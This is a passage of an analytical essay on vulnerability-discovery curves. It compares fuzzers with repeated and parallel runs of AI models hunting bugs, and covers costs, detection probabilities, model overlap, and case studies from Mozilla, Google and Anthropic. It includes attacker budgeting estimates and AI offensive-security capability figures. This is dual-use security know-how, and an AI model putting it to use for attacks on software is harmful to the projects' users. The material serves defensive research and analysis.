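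Stopping a campaign when progress stalls can still save a lot of machine time. Lipp and colleagues, cited by Kato and colleagues, decided when to stop 24-hour campaigns based on how far coverage had levelled off and which functions looked vulnerable. This ended the campaigns 6–12 hours early and missed fewer than 0.5 bugs on average. But Gao and colleagues, cited by Shirai and colleagues, found that 61.7% of the obstacles blocking greybox fuzzers came from the design of the harness. Improving the harness removes these obstacles, which more machines running the old one may never get past.

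### Deciding when to stop

The Microsoft Research post also contains an early attempt to turn a discovery curve into a budget. It describes the number of bugs found after N inputs as

U(N) = a₁ × (1 − e^(−p₁N)) + a₂ × (1 − e^(−p₂N)) + …

This is nearly the same as S(n), but with the bugs sorted into a few groups. The first group has a₁ bugs, each with detection probability p₁, and so on. One group fit the data scientist's own fuzzing data reasonably well, and three fit almost perfectly. The post doesn't include the data. Three groups also give six numbers to adjust, which makes it easy to fit a smooth curve closely. Unlike the logarithm, the equation levels off once every group is exhausted. The data scientist recounts a test that Microsoft staff presented in 2008, in which the curve still hadn't flattened after 27 million inputs.

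According to the post's rule for stopping, a company that cares only about money should keep fuzzing as long as

cost of finding the next bug + cost of handling it < cost of a vulnerability × chance that an outsider finds or exploits it

Suppose that a machine-day costs $1 and handling a bug costs $1,000. Each bug left in the product has a 10% chance of becoming a vulnerability in outsiders' hands, which would cost the company $100,000. The company should then pay up to $9,000 to find the next bug. If each doubling of effort finds one bug, the next bug takes about as many machine-days as the whole search so far, so the company should stop after about 9,000 machine-days.

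The Microsoft Research post applies the same rule to attackers, replacing the cost of a vulnerability with the benefit of exploiting it. If a government would pay $1 million for a vulnerability, then on the same curve and at the same prices it would keep searching until it had used about a million machine-days. That is nearly seven more doublings than the company paid for, and the government would find about seven vulnerabilities that the company left in the product. The calculation assumes that the product does not change. Each substantial change adds bugs that neither side has searched for, so both sides start again at the steep end of the curve for those bugs.

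## Running many copies of one AI model on the same code

The probability model for blackbox fuzzers also describes independent runs of an AI agent, with a run in place of an input. The chance that k runs find a bug with detection probability p is 1 − (1 − p)^k. To reach a 95% chance, one needs

k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Detection probability per run | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
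| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |

The formula suits separate AI runs better than it suits a greybox fuzzer, because every copy starts with the same model, prompt and code and doesn't affect the others. But p depends on the whole set-up, so the same model can have a different p for the same bug if it gets another prompt, other tools or a higher token limit.

Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, measured p for a single bug. He gave OpenAI's o3 the same 3,300 lines of Linux kernel code 100 times. The code contained a flaw in the kernel's file-sharing server that he had already found by hand. o3 found it in eight runs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in three and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines, it found the flaw once in 100 runs, and another of those runs exposed a similar flaw that he hadn't known about. These models are long out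 of date, but none of the newer studies below repeated an identical run as often.

Even 100 runs leave a small p very uncertain. One success in 100 is consistent with a p anywhere from about 0.03% to 5%, so reaching a 95% chance of finding the flaw in the larger file could take anywhere from about 50 to 12,000 runs.

The cost of finding a bug is the number of runs needed multiplied by the cost of each run. Hacktron, a company that sells automated code scanning, ran eight models up to ten times each on a login gateway with two known flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 found one of the flaws in five of seven runs, at about $79 a run. GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model, found the same flaw in three of ten runs, at about $2.80 a run. If those rates are right, a 95% chance of finding the flaw costs about $237 with Opus and $25 with nano. Hacktron concludes that many cheap runs are often better value. But the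 rates come from very few runs, and nano also reported about 78 suspected flaws per run, which somebody has to check.

Cheap runs are useless if p is zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the other flaw in all ten runs, which cost about $7 each. It might find that flaw in the next ten runs, or never. After k failures in a row, p is probably below 3/k, so even 1,000 failures don't rule out a 0.3% chance of success per run.

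### Many bugs with different chances

In a 2024 study, Brown and colleagues let language models attempt mathematical problems many times and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was right. The negative logarithm of the share of problems solved fell as a power of the number of attempts. Once most problems are solved, this quantity nearly equals the share still unsolved.

The pattern seems odd because the chance of still having failed on any single problem falls exponentially with repeated attempts, which is much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues explain it in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). Some problems have a very small chance of success per attempt, and the distribution of these chances across problems follows a power law near zero. The easy problems are solved early, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard on average.

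For bugs, suppose a program has 100 that a model is able to find, and the share with a detection probability below x is √x. Ten bugs then have a p below 1%, and one has a p below 0.01%. The expected results are:

| Runs | Bugs found | Bugs still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 67 |
| 4 | 59 | 41 |
| 16 | 78 | 22 |
| 64 | 89 | 11 |
| 256 | 94 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 97 | 3 |

Each time the number of runs quadruples, the number of undiscovered bugs halves, which is a power law. The number of bugs found still levels off, and the last 768 runs find only about three more bugs.

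This power law differs from the heavier tail in the fuzzing model, where the number of bugs found keeps growing as a power of effort. In the table's example, each range of p from one value down to half that value contains about 30% fewer bugs than the range above it, so each doubling of runs eventually adds fewer bugs than the previous doubling. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling would keep adding the same number.

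A benchmark has a fixed set of problems, so the success rate on it has to level off eventually. Nobody knows how many very hard bugs a real program contains, so the mathematical results can't show which of these curves copies of a model would follow on real code. Finding out requires counting the distinct bugs found over repeated runs.

### Ten identical scans

The closest thing to such a count comes from Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*. Their system turns past security fixes into rules, lists the places in a program where a rule might apply, and asks a language model to judge each one. They ran it ten times on the same version of Pillow, an image library for Python. In every run, OpenAI's small model gpt-5-mini judged the same 8,115 places. Averaged over all ways of choosing runs from the ten, the results were:

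| Runs | Distinct findings | Added by the last run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 134 |
| 2 | 166 | 32 |
| 3 | 184 | 18 |
| 5 | 208 | – |
| 10 | 243 | 5.5 |

Doubling the number of runs from one to two added 32 findings, and doubling it from five to ten added 35. Over this short range, the curve is close to the logarithmic curve in the 2020 fuzzing study. A run cost about $161, so each new finding cost $1.20 in the first run, $5 in the second and $29 in the tenth.

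Wu and colleagues expect the curve to level off. They used a formula similar to the ecological one for missing paths and estimated that this set-up could report about 302 places in all. Such formulas tend to give a lower limit, and ten runs are too few to show whether the curve will level off. If growth stayed logarithmic, the total would pass 302 after about 35 runs.

Nobody ran the code to check the model's findings, either. Of the 243 places, 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 in only one. A place flagged in one run out of ten may be a subtle bug or a false alarm, so the curve for real bugs could be much flatter.

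*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It ran the same scans of JavaScript code five times with each model and compared the findings with a reference list from Snyk's own code analyser. Of the 158 listed flaws that the models found, 134 appeared in all five scans. Of the 161 findings that were not on the list, 80 appeared in only one scan and 22 in all five. Repeat scans therefore added few listed flaws but many unlisted findings. Some of the unlisted findings may be real bugs that the analyser missed. Others may be duplicates, because the same mistake reported on a different line counted as a new finding.

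Where reviewers did check the findings, a second run still found more flaws. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), where "harness" means the software around the model, ran each model twice and reviewed the results. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of all confirmed flaws appeared in both runs. A second run therefore added 9% to 48% to the first run's total. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave the same results in all three repetitions, though Gemini came close.

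Returns from repeated runs can also stop almost immediately. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether an agent could reproduce 100 known Linux kernel bugs. The agent reproduced 56 in one run and 52 in the next, with 45 in common, for a total of 63. If every bug had had the same 54% chance of being reproduced in each run, two runs would have reproduced about 79. A third attempt at the 37 failures added one bug, and further attempts added none. Most of the bugs evidently had a chance of success near one or near zero, and few were in between, where repeated runs help. Reproducing a known bug is easier than discovering an unknown one, so the split could be different in a search for new bugs.

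### Voting and pooling

One study seems to show that repetition hardly helps. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to judge whether code is vulnerable. They asked it the same question 1, 4, 8 or 16 times and took the majority answer. They saw little or no gain beyond 4 to 16 queries.

A majority vote measures what the model usually answers. Pooling the findings, as Wu and colleagues did, keeps everything that any run reported. The results differ widely for a bug that a model notices only occasionally:

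| Chance that one run reports the place | Majority of 15 runs reports it | At least one of 15 runs reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | about 1 in 160,000 | 71% |
| 60% | 79% | almost 100% |

As the number of votes grows, the majority comes to report every bug with a p above 50% and miss every bug with a p below it. After that, adding copies doesn't change the result. Voting should therefore produce a plateau like the one Nie and colleagues found, and that plateau is little help in estimating how many distinct bugs a large number of copies would find.

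Majority voting across runs reduces false alarms. If each run has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a harmless function, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 runs will report it, but only about a 1 in 30,000 chance that a majority will. Pooling the reports from every run therefore makes sense only with another way to reject false ones, such as requiring a test case that crashes the program.

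### Blind spots that every copy shares

In the Pillow experiment, more runs could not have found most of the missed flaws, because the system never passed their locations to the model. The old version that Wu and colleagues scanned contained 21 vulnerabilities that later became public, and only five were in the places the model was given. Repetition worked well for those five, since a typical run reported one and the ten runs together reported four.

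The other 16 never reached the model. The system did not list 14 of them, in eight cases because it had no rule for that type of weakness, and a filter removed the other two. Because the software around the model excluded all 16, their detection probability was zero no matter how many copies ran. A new rule or a looser filter could have helped.

Gaps in a model's judgement are harder to identify. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on business-logic flaws, where an application lets a user do something its own rules should forbid. One flaw let an ordinary user create an access token in an administrator's name. Nothing crashes, and the request looks like any other. The most common reason for failure, in about 35% of failed attempts, was that the agent did not work out which users should be denied which actions. If a model never infers a rule, all its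 copies are likely to miss violations of it. But each system had only one attempt per flaw and setting, so the results can't show whether a failure was due to a blind spot or bad luck.

A blind spot can also be partial. The system had passed places in Pillow to the model in batches, and Wu and colleagues found that when the verdict on one disputed place changed between runs, the verdicts on others in the same batch tended to change too, because one line of reasoning had decided several cases at once. This makes a single run's results more variable but doesn't change the average curve, which depends only on the runs being independent.

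### Longer runs

The same money can buy fewer, longer runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the success rate of AI agents on its hacking tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used per attempt, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI found that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget reached 10 million tokens, and that some tasks needed up to 50 million. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens in its simulated computer networks, and that recent models gain the most from higher limits.

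These results resemble the first law of fuzzing, and the explanation may be similar. If the tokens required per task are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the token budget lets the model solve the same number of additional tasks. But AISI counts solved tasks, each with a known goal, rather than distinct bugs in one program. It also warns that its samples are too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

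The average success rate does not show whether longer runs beat more copies. Suppose agents solve 10% of tasks with a million tokens and 30% with 16 million. If every task has a 10% chance of being solved at the lower budget, 16 short runs solve 81% of the tasks with the same number of tokens as one long run. If the agents instead solve the same 10% of tasks every time, 16 short runs still solve only 10%. Repeating the runs on each task is necessary to find out which case is closer to the truth.

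Short runs probably can't solve some tasks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* describes an exercise that takes a human expert about 20 hours. No model that the institute tested solved it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Thirty separate copies with a million tokens each would repeat the opening steps thirty times. The Decoder also reports that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week.

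A longer run can also be wasted if the agent is on the wrong track. Yang and colleagues chose ten flaws that six systems had all missed when limited to 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. They then raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50 and added two newer models. They planned for each of the eight systems to try each flaw once with the source code and once without, for 160 attempts in total. The providers' safeguards blocked 21, including all 20 by GPT-6 Astra. Eight of the remaining 139 attempts succeeded, on three of the ten flaws.

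Five of those eight successes came within the original limits, so at most three needed the larger budget. Four of the eight came from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, which had both missed the same flaws in the first test. At least one of these four came within the original limits, so it needed only a second try. The other four came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the added models. On one application, GPT-5.6 Sol spent its full hour and $27.62 on hypotheses about password resets, login sessions and two-factor authentication without finding the flaw. A fresh copy might have started somewhere else.

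Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, also found that spending more does not reliably lead to success. They studied 200 runs on CyberGym, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, in which the agent has to produce an input that crashes the program. With the same underlying model, one agent solved all ten tasks for $8.58 in total, while another solved five for $49.34. This shows that money spent is a poor measure of search effort across different agents. It doesn't show what a larger budget would do for either agent, because each combination was run only once and hard tasks naturally use more tokens.

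### Dividing the code

Independent copies of a model may all look in the same place. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers told each copy to focus on a different file to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and the copies started with the highest-rated files.

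Assigning each copy a different file helps more when the copies would otherwise choose the same files. Suppose a project has 100 files, and a run that concentrates on the right file finds a particular bug half of the time. If 100 copies each choose a file at random, the chance that at least one finds the bug is 39%. Assigning one copy to each file raises this modestly, to 50%. But copies with the same prompt probably favour the files that look most dangerous. If only one copy in 1,000 would choose the right file, 100 undirected copies have a 5% chance of finding the bug, compared with 50% for one copy per file.

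A narrower task may also make each run more likely to succeed. In Heelan's test, o3 found the flaw in 8% of runs on the smaller piece of code (a prompt of about 27,000 tokens) and 1% of runs on the larger one (about 100,000 tokens). Even if covering the larger piece took ten small prompts, they would use as many input tokens as 2.7 runs on all of it, which would have about a 3% chance of finding the flaw. The difference between eight successes and one could partly be luck, and Heelan knew which code to include.

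Dividing the code can create new blind spots. A copy that focuses on one file may miss a bug that depends on how two files interact, although it can usually read the others. If the money runs out before the copies search the low-rated files, they are unlikely to find a bug there. The same model rates and searches the files, so it may give low ratings to code whose dangers it does not recognise.

### Sharing notes

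Copies can instead share notes on what they have already tried. These notes serve the same purpose as the shared corpus that made a large difference to parallel greybox fuzzers. Hacktron describes a simple version with one agent. A researcher told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make five passes over the login gateway, write down its findings after each pass and read them before the next to avoid repeating itself. The session cost about $200 in tokens and exposed real vulnerabilities. But the researcher also suggested a direction for a further pass, and Hacktron did not compare the result with separate runs that cost the same.

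Every fresh copy has to read the code again, and notes could save some of that cost. Lu and colleagues found that locating and understanding code took 43% of all tokens in their 200 runs, and working out what might be wrong and how to trigger it took another 17%. If copies could share all their reading for free, and tokens cost the same at every stage, the same money would pay for about 1.8 times as many runs, which on a logarithmic curve would gain less than one doubling.

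The actual saving would be smaller, since a copy still has to read the notes and much of the code. Lu and colleagues built a tool that records the evidence an agent gathers during a run. On 20 tasks, it cut the total cost by 18% for one agent and 24% for another, without lowering their success rates. They did not test passing the record from one copy to another.

The larger benefit would come from steering copies towards ideas that no other copy has tried. However, a wrong note could mislead every copy that reads it. If the first copy wrongly records that a function is safe, the others may skip it, whereas independent copies would each have had a chance to find the flaw. None of these studies compares independent and note-sharing copies at equal cost.

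### Runs in the thousands

Carlini and colleagues report the largest run counts, but they don't show how the number of findings grew with the number of runs. About 1,000 runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts network connections, and produced several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding took about 25 runs and less than $500 on average. Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities, one of them 16 years old.

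The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Most of the 1,000 runs were assigned to other files, so the run or runs on the right file may have had a good chance of finding the flaw, much higher than the overall success rate of 0.1%.

In another test, Mythos Preview made one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 open-source projects. It produced 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity grades and a small number of more severe ones. Because each entry point got only one run, the test does not measure what more runs on the same entry point would have added. Carlini and colleagues also graded only the worst crash for each entry point, so the test has the same limitation as the fuzzing counts that include at most one bug per program.

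In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan reports that OpenAI has said its bug-finding agent Aardvark finds more and better bugs the more tokens it uses, but he gives no figures. He asks AI companies to publish how many billions of tokens they use on hard targets such as the Linux kernel and Firefox, and what results they get.

Nobody appears to have published data on how the number of distinct bugs grows when thousands of copies search the same code. The ten scans of Pillow can only suggest a range for one set-up. 1,000 runs would report about 300 places in the code if the estimated ceiling is right, or about 460 if the count kept growing logarithmically. With logarithmic growth, the thousandth run would have about a 1 in 20 chance of adding a new place, so each new, unconfirmed finding would cost about $3,400 at that point.

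## What a different search method or a better model adds

All the curves so far describe one searcher with a growing budget. The thousandth run of gpt-5-mini on Pillow would add little because 999 identical runs had come before it. A different fuzzer, a new harness or a better model changes the probability of finding each bug. This can help as much as running ten times as many machines, or more machines than anyone could build.

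### What a higher detection probability is worth

If each input has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing a bug, a fuzzer that tries 100,000 inputs has a 9.5% chance of finding it. Ten machines try a million inputs in the same time, which raises the chance to 63%. One machine can also reach 63% with a new method that raises the chance per input to one in 100,000. For n inputs and a small probability p per input, the chance of finding the bug is about 1 − e^(−np), so it depends only on the product of n and p.

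If a method raises p tenfold for every remaining bug, it needs a tenth of the effort to find the same number of bugs. In the program with 1,000 bugs that Böhme and Falk simulated, 1,024 machines find 339 on average. With every p ten times as high, they would find about 443, the same number that 10,240 machines would have found before. Anywhere on the straight part of the discovery curve, the gain is about 104 bugs, the same as from doubling the number of machines 3.3 times.

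An AI agent's chance of finding a bug in one run can be high enough that a tenfold increase replaces more than ten runs. One run with an 80% chance of finding a bug is about as likely to find it as 19 runs with an 8% chance each. If a better model finds hard bugs ten times as often but costs ten times as much per run, it saves time but no money.

The exchange rate between methods and machines depends on how small p was before. Suppose a new method gives each of four bugs a chance of one in 100,000 per input:

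| Chance per input with the old method | Old machines needed to match one new machine |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10 |
| 1 in a trillion | 10 million |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| 0 | no number is enough |

In practice, the third row is as hopeless as the last.

### Grammars, harnesses and settings

A bug in a JavaScript engine, for example, can end up in the lower rows because the engine rejects text that is not a valid program before most of its code runs. A blackbox fuzzer that guesses random bytes would write the seven-character statement "x=[1,2]" about once in 72 quadrillion tries, or once in 20 years at OSS-Fuzz's 2017 speed. One more character would raise that to 5,000 years. Starting from valid files helps, but most random changes still break the syntax. A grammar-aware fuzzer builds statements from the language's rules, so nearly every input passes the syntax check.

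Fratric (2021) reports that his grammar-based fuzzer Domato found more than 40 vulnerabilities in WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari. He later adapted Fuzzilli to Internet Explorer's JavaScript engine and added grammar-based mutation to his own blackbox fuzzer, and the two approaches found three security issues in that engine. These totals show that the method works, but they don't measure how many of the same bugs an older fuzzer would have found on more machines. A grammar can also make some bugs less likely to be found, because a fuzzer that writes only valid programs will never find a bug in the code that handles invalid ones.

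A new harness can raise p from zero if it calls code that no earlier harness reached. Google (2024) had a language model write harnesses for open-source projects. One exposed a vulnerability that had probably existed for two decades and that, as far as Google could tell, no existing human-written harness could have reached. Another exposed a new vulnerability in a function of the cJSON library that a human-written harness already tested. Google attributes this to different flags and settings putting the same lines of code into different states, which line coverage does not record.

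Settings also mattered in an early success for Google's BigSleep agent. In 2024 it found an exploitable memory error in the database library SQLite that neither OSS-Fuzz nor the project's own tests had found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Researchers Claim First Vulnerability Found Using AI*, the fuzzers lacked the configuration and code version needed to trigger it. Someone could have added both without AI, but they would have needed to know which configuration to try.

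### Bugs that do not crash

Fuzzers do worst on logic bugs, where a program breaks one of its own rules without crashing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs of this kind in SQLite and three libraries that compress data or read images. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unpatched source code and asked it for an input on which the patched and unpatched versions behave differently. They tried each method three times per bug, first with the code alone and then with a statement of the rule that the bug breaks:

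| Method | Found with code alone | Found with code and rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| Model writes an informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Model assists a fuzzer | 0 | 1 |

A fourth method, symbolic execution, works out which inputs would lead the program down a given path. It found no bugs with the code alone. With the rule as well, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code while using this method, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them.

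All 63 fuzzing runs without the rule failed, so their average chance of success was probably below 5%. The reviewing agent found almost twice as much when it knew the rule, with the same model and number of runs. More copies might have narrowed that gap, but only for bugs whose rule the model sometimes works out by itself.

The researchers also compared models, using code review without the rules. Of the 21 bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 five and Claude Mythos 5.2 fifteen. Memory may explain part of the increase. Asked about the bugs without seeing the code, the two older models recalled none, while Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed by the end of 2024. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 one and Mythos 5.2 five. The improvement is therefore probably real, though nine bugs is a small sample and Anthropic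 was testing its own models.

The improvement is harder to express as a number of copies of the older model, because three failed runs are compatible with a detection probability as high as 63%. Opus 4.5 might have found most of the remaining bugs in another ten runs, or it might not have found any of them in ten thousand.

### Fuzzilli and BigSleep on the same engine

Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, has made the most careful comparison between a fuzzer and an AI agent on one target. The comparison covers reports about Chrome's V8 engine from April to September 2026. The fuzzer is a strong baseline because Groß, Koch and colleagues designed it specifically to find vulnerabilities in the compilers inside JavaScript engines (*FUZZILLI*, 2023).

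Which system comes out ahead depends on what one counts:

| Reports | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 441 | 316 |
| Classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 45 | 37 |

BigSleep's lead in the first row comes partly from configuration and integration problems, which are real bugs but have little effect on security. In one, the mechanism that blocks unsafe settings did not yet work properly. Fuzzilli's lead in the second row includes duplicates that the automatic sorting missed. For example, software opened and closed one report on the same day, most likely because the fix for another bug had removed the crash. Groß therefore counts a vulnerability as actionable only if nobody marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour and at least one code fix refers to it. He calls the result roughly a tie.

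Groß gives two figures for the overlap. Matching the two systems' reports in Chrome's bug tracker gives 25%, but he warns that this method tends to underestimate overlap. One reason is that once developers fix a bug reported by one system, the other can no longer find it. He therefore also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, and estimated that both systems could in principle find about 60% of them. That estimate could be too high if the model's training data described some of the older bugs.

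How much a second method adds depends on the overlap. If overlap means the share of all distinct vulnerabilities that both systems found, a 25% overlap implies that they shared about 16, and BigSleep added 29 to Fuzzilli's 37. If each system had found the same number but the overlap were 60%, they would have shared 31 and BigSleep would have added only 14. Even that would be an increase of more than a third, and Groß recommends using both methods.

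Each system finds some bugs that the other misses because they work differently. Fuzzilli detects a bug only if it causes a visible fault, so an agent that reads the code is better suited to finding a security setting that silently fails to apply. Groß and Smith said in a conference talk that concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, are also hard to find through fuzzing. A fuzzer has the advantage when a bug requires a combination of operations that no reader would suspect, because it tries combinations without needing a reason to suspect them.

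Groß did not compare cost per bug, so the figures cannot show that adding BigSleep was a better use of money than adding Fuzzilli instances.

### Three models on the same code

Different AI models may also complement each other. Echo, a software security company, tested this in November 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each model searched two Java libraries and one JavaScript package once, with the same surrounding software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*, the nine runs produced 446 raw findings, which clean-up and deduplication reduced to 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 were each reported by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

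Echo concludes that a defender who relies on one model may never see the vulnerability that an attacker finds with another. But runs of the same model also differ, and Echo did not measure by how much. Suppose the code contained 288 issues and every run of a single model had a one in six chance of reporting each of them. Three runs would then give almost exactly Echo's result:

| Reported by | Echo's three models | Expected from three runs of one model |
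|---|---|---|
| One of the three | 100 | 100 |
| Two of the three | 20 | 20 |
| All three | 1 | 1.3 |

The match does not show that the models are interchangeable. Real issues vary in difficulty, and repeated runs of one model would tend to agree on the easy ones. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, 35% to 83% of the confirmed flaws appeared in both runs of the same model. Pairs of Echo's models agreed on only about 9% of the issues that either model reported. This suggests that the models differ, but the code and the software around the models also differed. Most of Echo's issues are also unconfirmed, and false alarms tend to appear in only one run, which lowers the overlap further.

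Echo tested only the 55 findings that the models rated High or Critical. Of these, 42 passed: 25 from Mythos, nine from GLM and eight from GPT. Some may be the same bug found by two models. The models' strengths varied by project. GPT-5.6 Sol had six of the seven passes on one Java library, while GLM-5.3 found six validated issues in the other Java library that its rivals missed.

In *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026), only Mythos found a flaw that lets 512 bytes of bad input crash a service. GLM had never opened that part of the code, and GPT had read it while looking for a different kind of attack. Two copies of the same model could also differ in either of these ways. Smith adds that GLM-5.3, one of the three models compared, wrote the test exploits used to validate all the findings.

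Repeating each model's runs would separate the two explanations. The security firm A Security repeated runs in a test of its own product, using web applications with 14 planted vulnerabilities each. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% of the vulnerabilities per run. Across three runs combined, GLM found all of them and Gemini found 93%. Any two runs that each find 86% must share at least 72% of the vulnerabilities, so the overlap was high. But the firm gave every model the same 100 leads, which removes much of the variation in where a model searches.

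In tests by the security company Vidoc, described in The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the old OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 reproduced it in none of three. If each model had a 50% chance per run, a split this complete, in either direction, would occur about once in 32 times.

When such differences are real, mixing models finds far more bugs than running more copies of one. Suppose model A finds each of 50 bugs in 10% of runs and each of another 50 in 0.1%, while model B's chances are reversed. On average, 100 runs of model A find about 55 of the 100 bugs, while 50 runs of each model find more than 99. If model B had the same chance as model A of finding each bug, mixing them would gain nothing.

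### Hundreds of bugs in well-fuzzed browsers

Mozilla's work on Firefox is the best-documented case of a new method finding many bugs in heavily fuzzed code. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a scan with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148, and that the company's first evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Firefox shipped about 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025, between 60 and 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

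The change of model was only one cause of the rise from 22 to 271, so the rise does not measure how much better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits much better software around the models. After the first scan, Mozilla built its own system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure, so that an agent could run test cases and discard suspected bugs it could not reproduce. The first scan also focused on the JavaScript engine, according to Maruccia's *Mozilla says Claude AI uncovered over 100 Firefox bugs*. The later system assigned individual files across the browser to separate jobs.

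Mozilla's public bug reports show why fuzzers had missed some of the bugs. One test case adds more than 65,535 rows to an HTML table and uses a special setting for a cell's height, which overflows a 16-bit number. Fuzzers had run for years without producing that combination. Another test case imitates a malicious DNS server, which a harness that only passes bytes to a parser cannot do. Several other bugs let code escape the sandbox that confines a web page, and Mozilla calls bugs of this type notoriously difficult to find by fuzzing.

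The probability of detecting these bugs clearly rose. But a new method's first pass always starts on the steep part of the discovery curve, as a project's first sessions in OSS-Fuzz do, so it doesn't show how the curve continues. In the Pillow scans, a second identical run increased the total number of findings by about a quarter. If the same held for Firefox, repeating the search that found 271 vulnerabilities would add about 65.

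Mozilla has not published such a repeat. It shipped more of these fixes in smaller updates around version 150, but the updates don't show how much more searching the fixes took. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026) reports that the team plans to move from scanning files to scanning patches as developers submit them. That would make sense if a first pass had removed most of the bugs the model can find in the old code, but checking every change is good practice however many remain.

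Mozilla says it has found no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find and Mythos Preview cannot. But a model may still miss individual bugs. In Anthropic's logic-bug test, the later Mythos 5 missed ten of the 21 bugs when it had only the code.

The evidence from Google is similar. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases after years of fuzzing on thousands of machines, but the total doesn't separate the first AI pass from later ones. The mix of bugs has also changed. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's finding that AI-discovered vulnerabilities are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. Raising every detection probability uniformly would not change the mix in this way, but pointing the AI at more exposed code could.

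Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it once found a few a year, roughly fifty times as many. More machines alone could hardly produce such an increase. If the total number of bugs found grows with the logarithm of machine time, a search that has already run for ten years would need more than a thousand times as many machines to find fifty times its usual number of bugs in the eleventh year.

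Signs of repetition have also appeared in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to Anthropic's models and keeps a public register of their findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck showing that Anthropic added 4,613 findings between September and November 2026 and marked more than a third of that number as duplicates. A search that is using up the easier bugs would produce this pattern, but so would slower removal of duplicates from earlier findings or more people searching the same projects.

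### Faster searchers and more creative ones

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models two ways AI could improve a search, using the formula R(t) = C × t^(−α). A faster searcher has a larger C. The paper calls a searcher with a small α creative, because it keeps finding vulnerabilities after the easy ones are gone.

Its human baseline comes from a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders for vulnerabilities. There α was about 0.4, and C was about six vulnerabilities a week. One imagined AI has the same α but works ten times as fast, which multiplies its weekly finds by 10^0.6, or about four. Another works at human speed but has an α of 0.04. For a blackbox fuzzer, the paper's C is 85.5, which corresponds to an α of 3. The formula then gives these numbers of new vulnerabilities per week:

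| Searcher | Week 1 | Week 10 | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Faster AI | 24 | 9.5 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| More creative AI | 6 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Blackbox fuzzer | 86 | 0.09 | 0.0006 | almost 0 |

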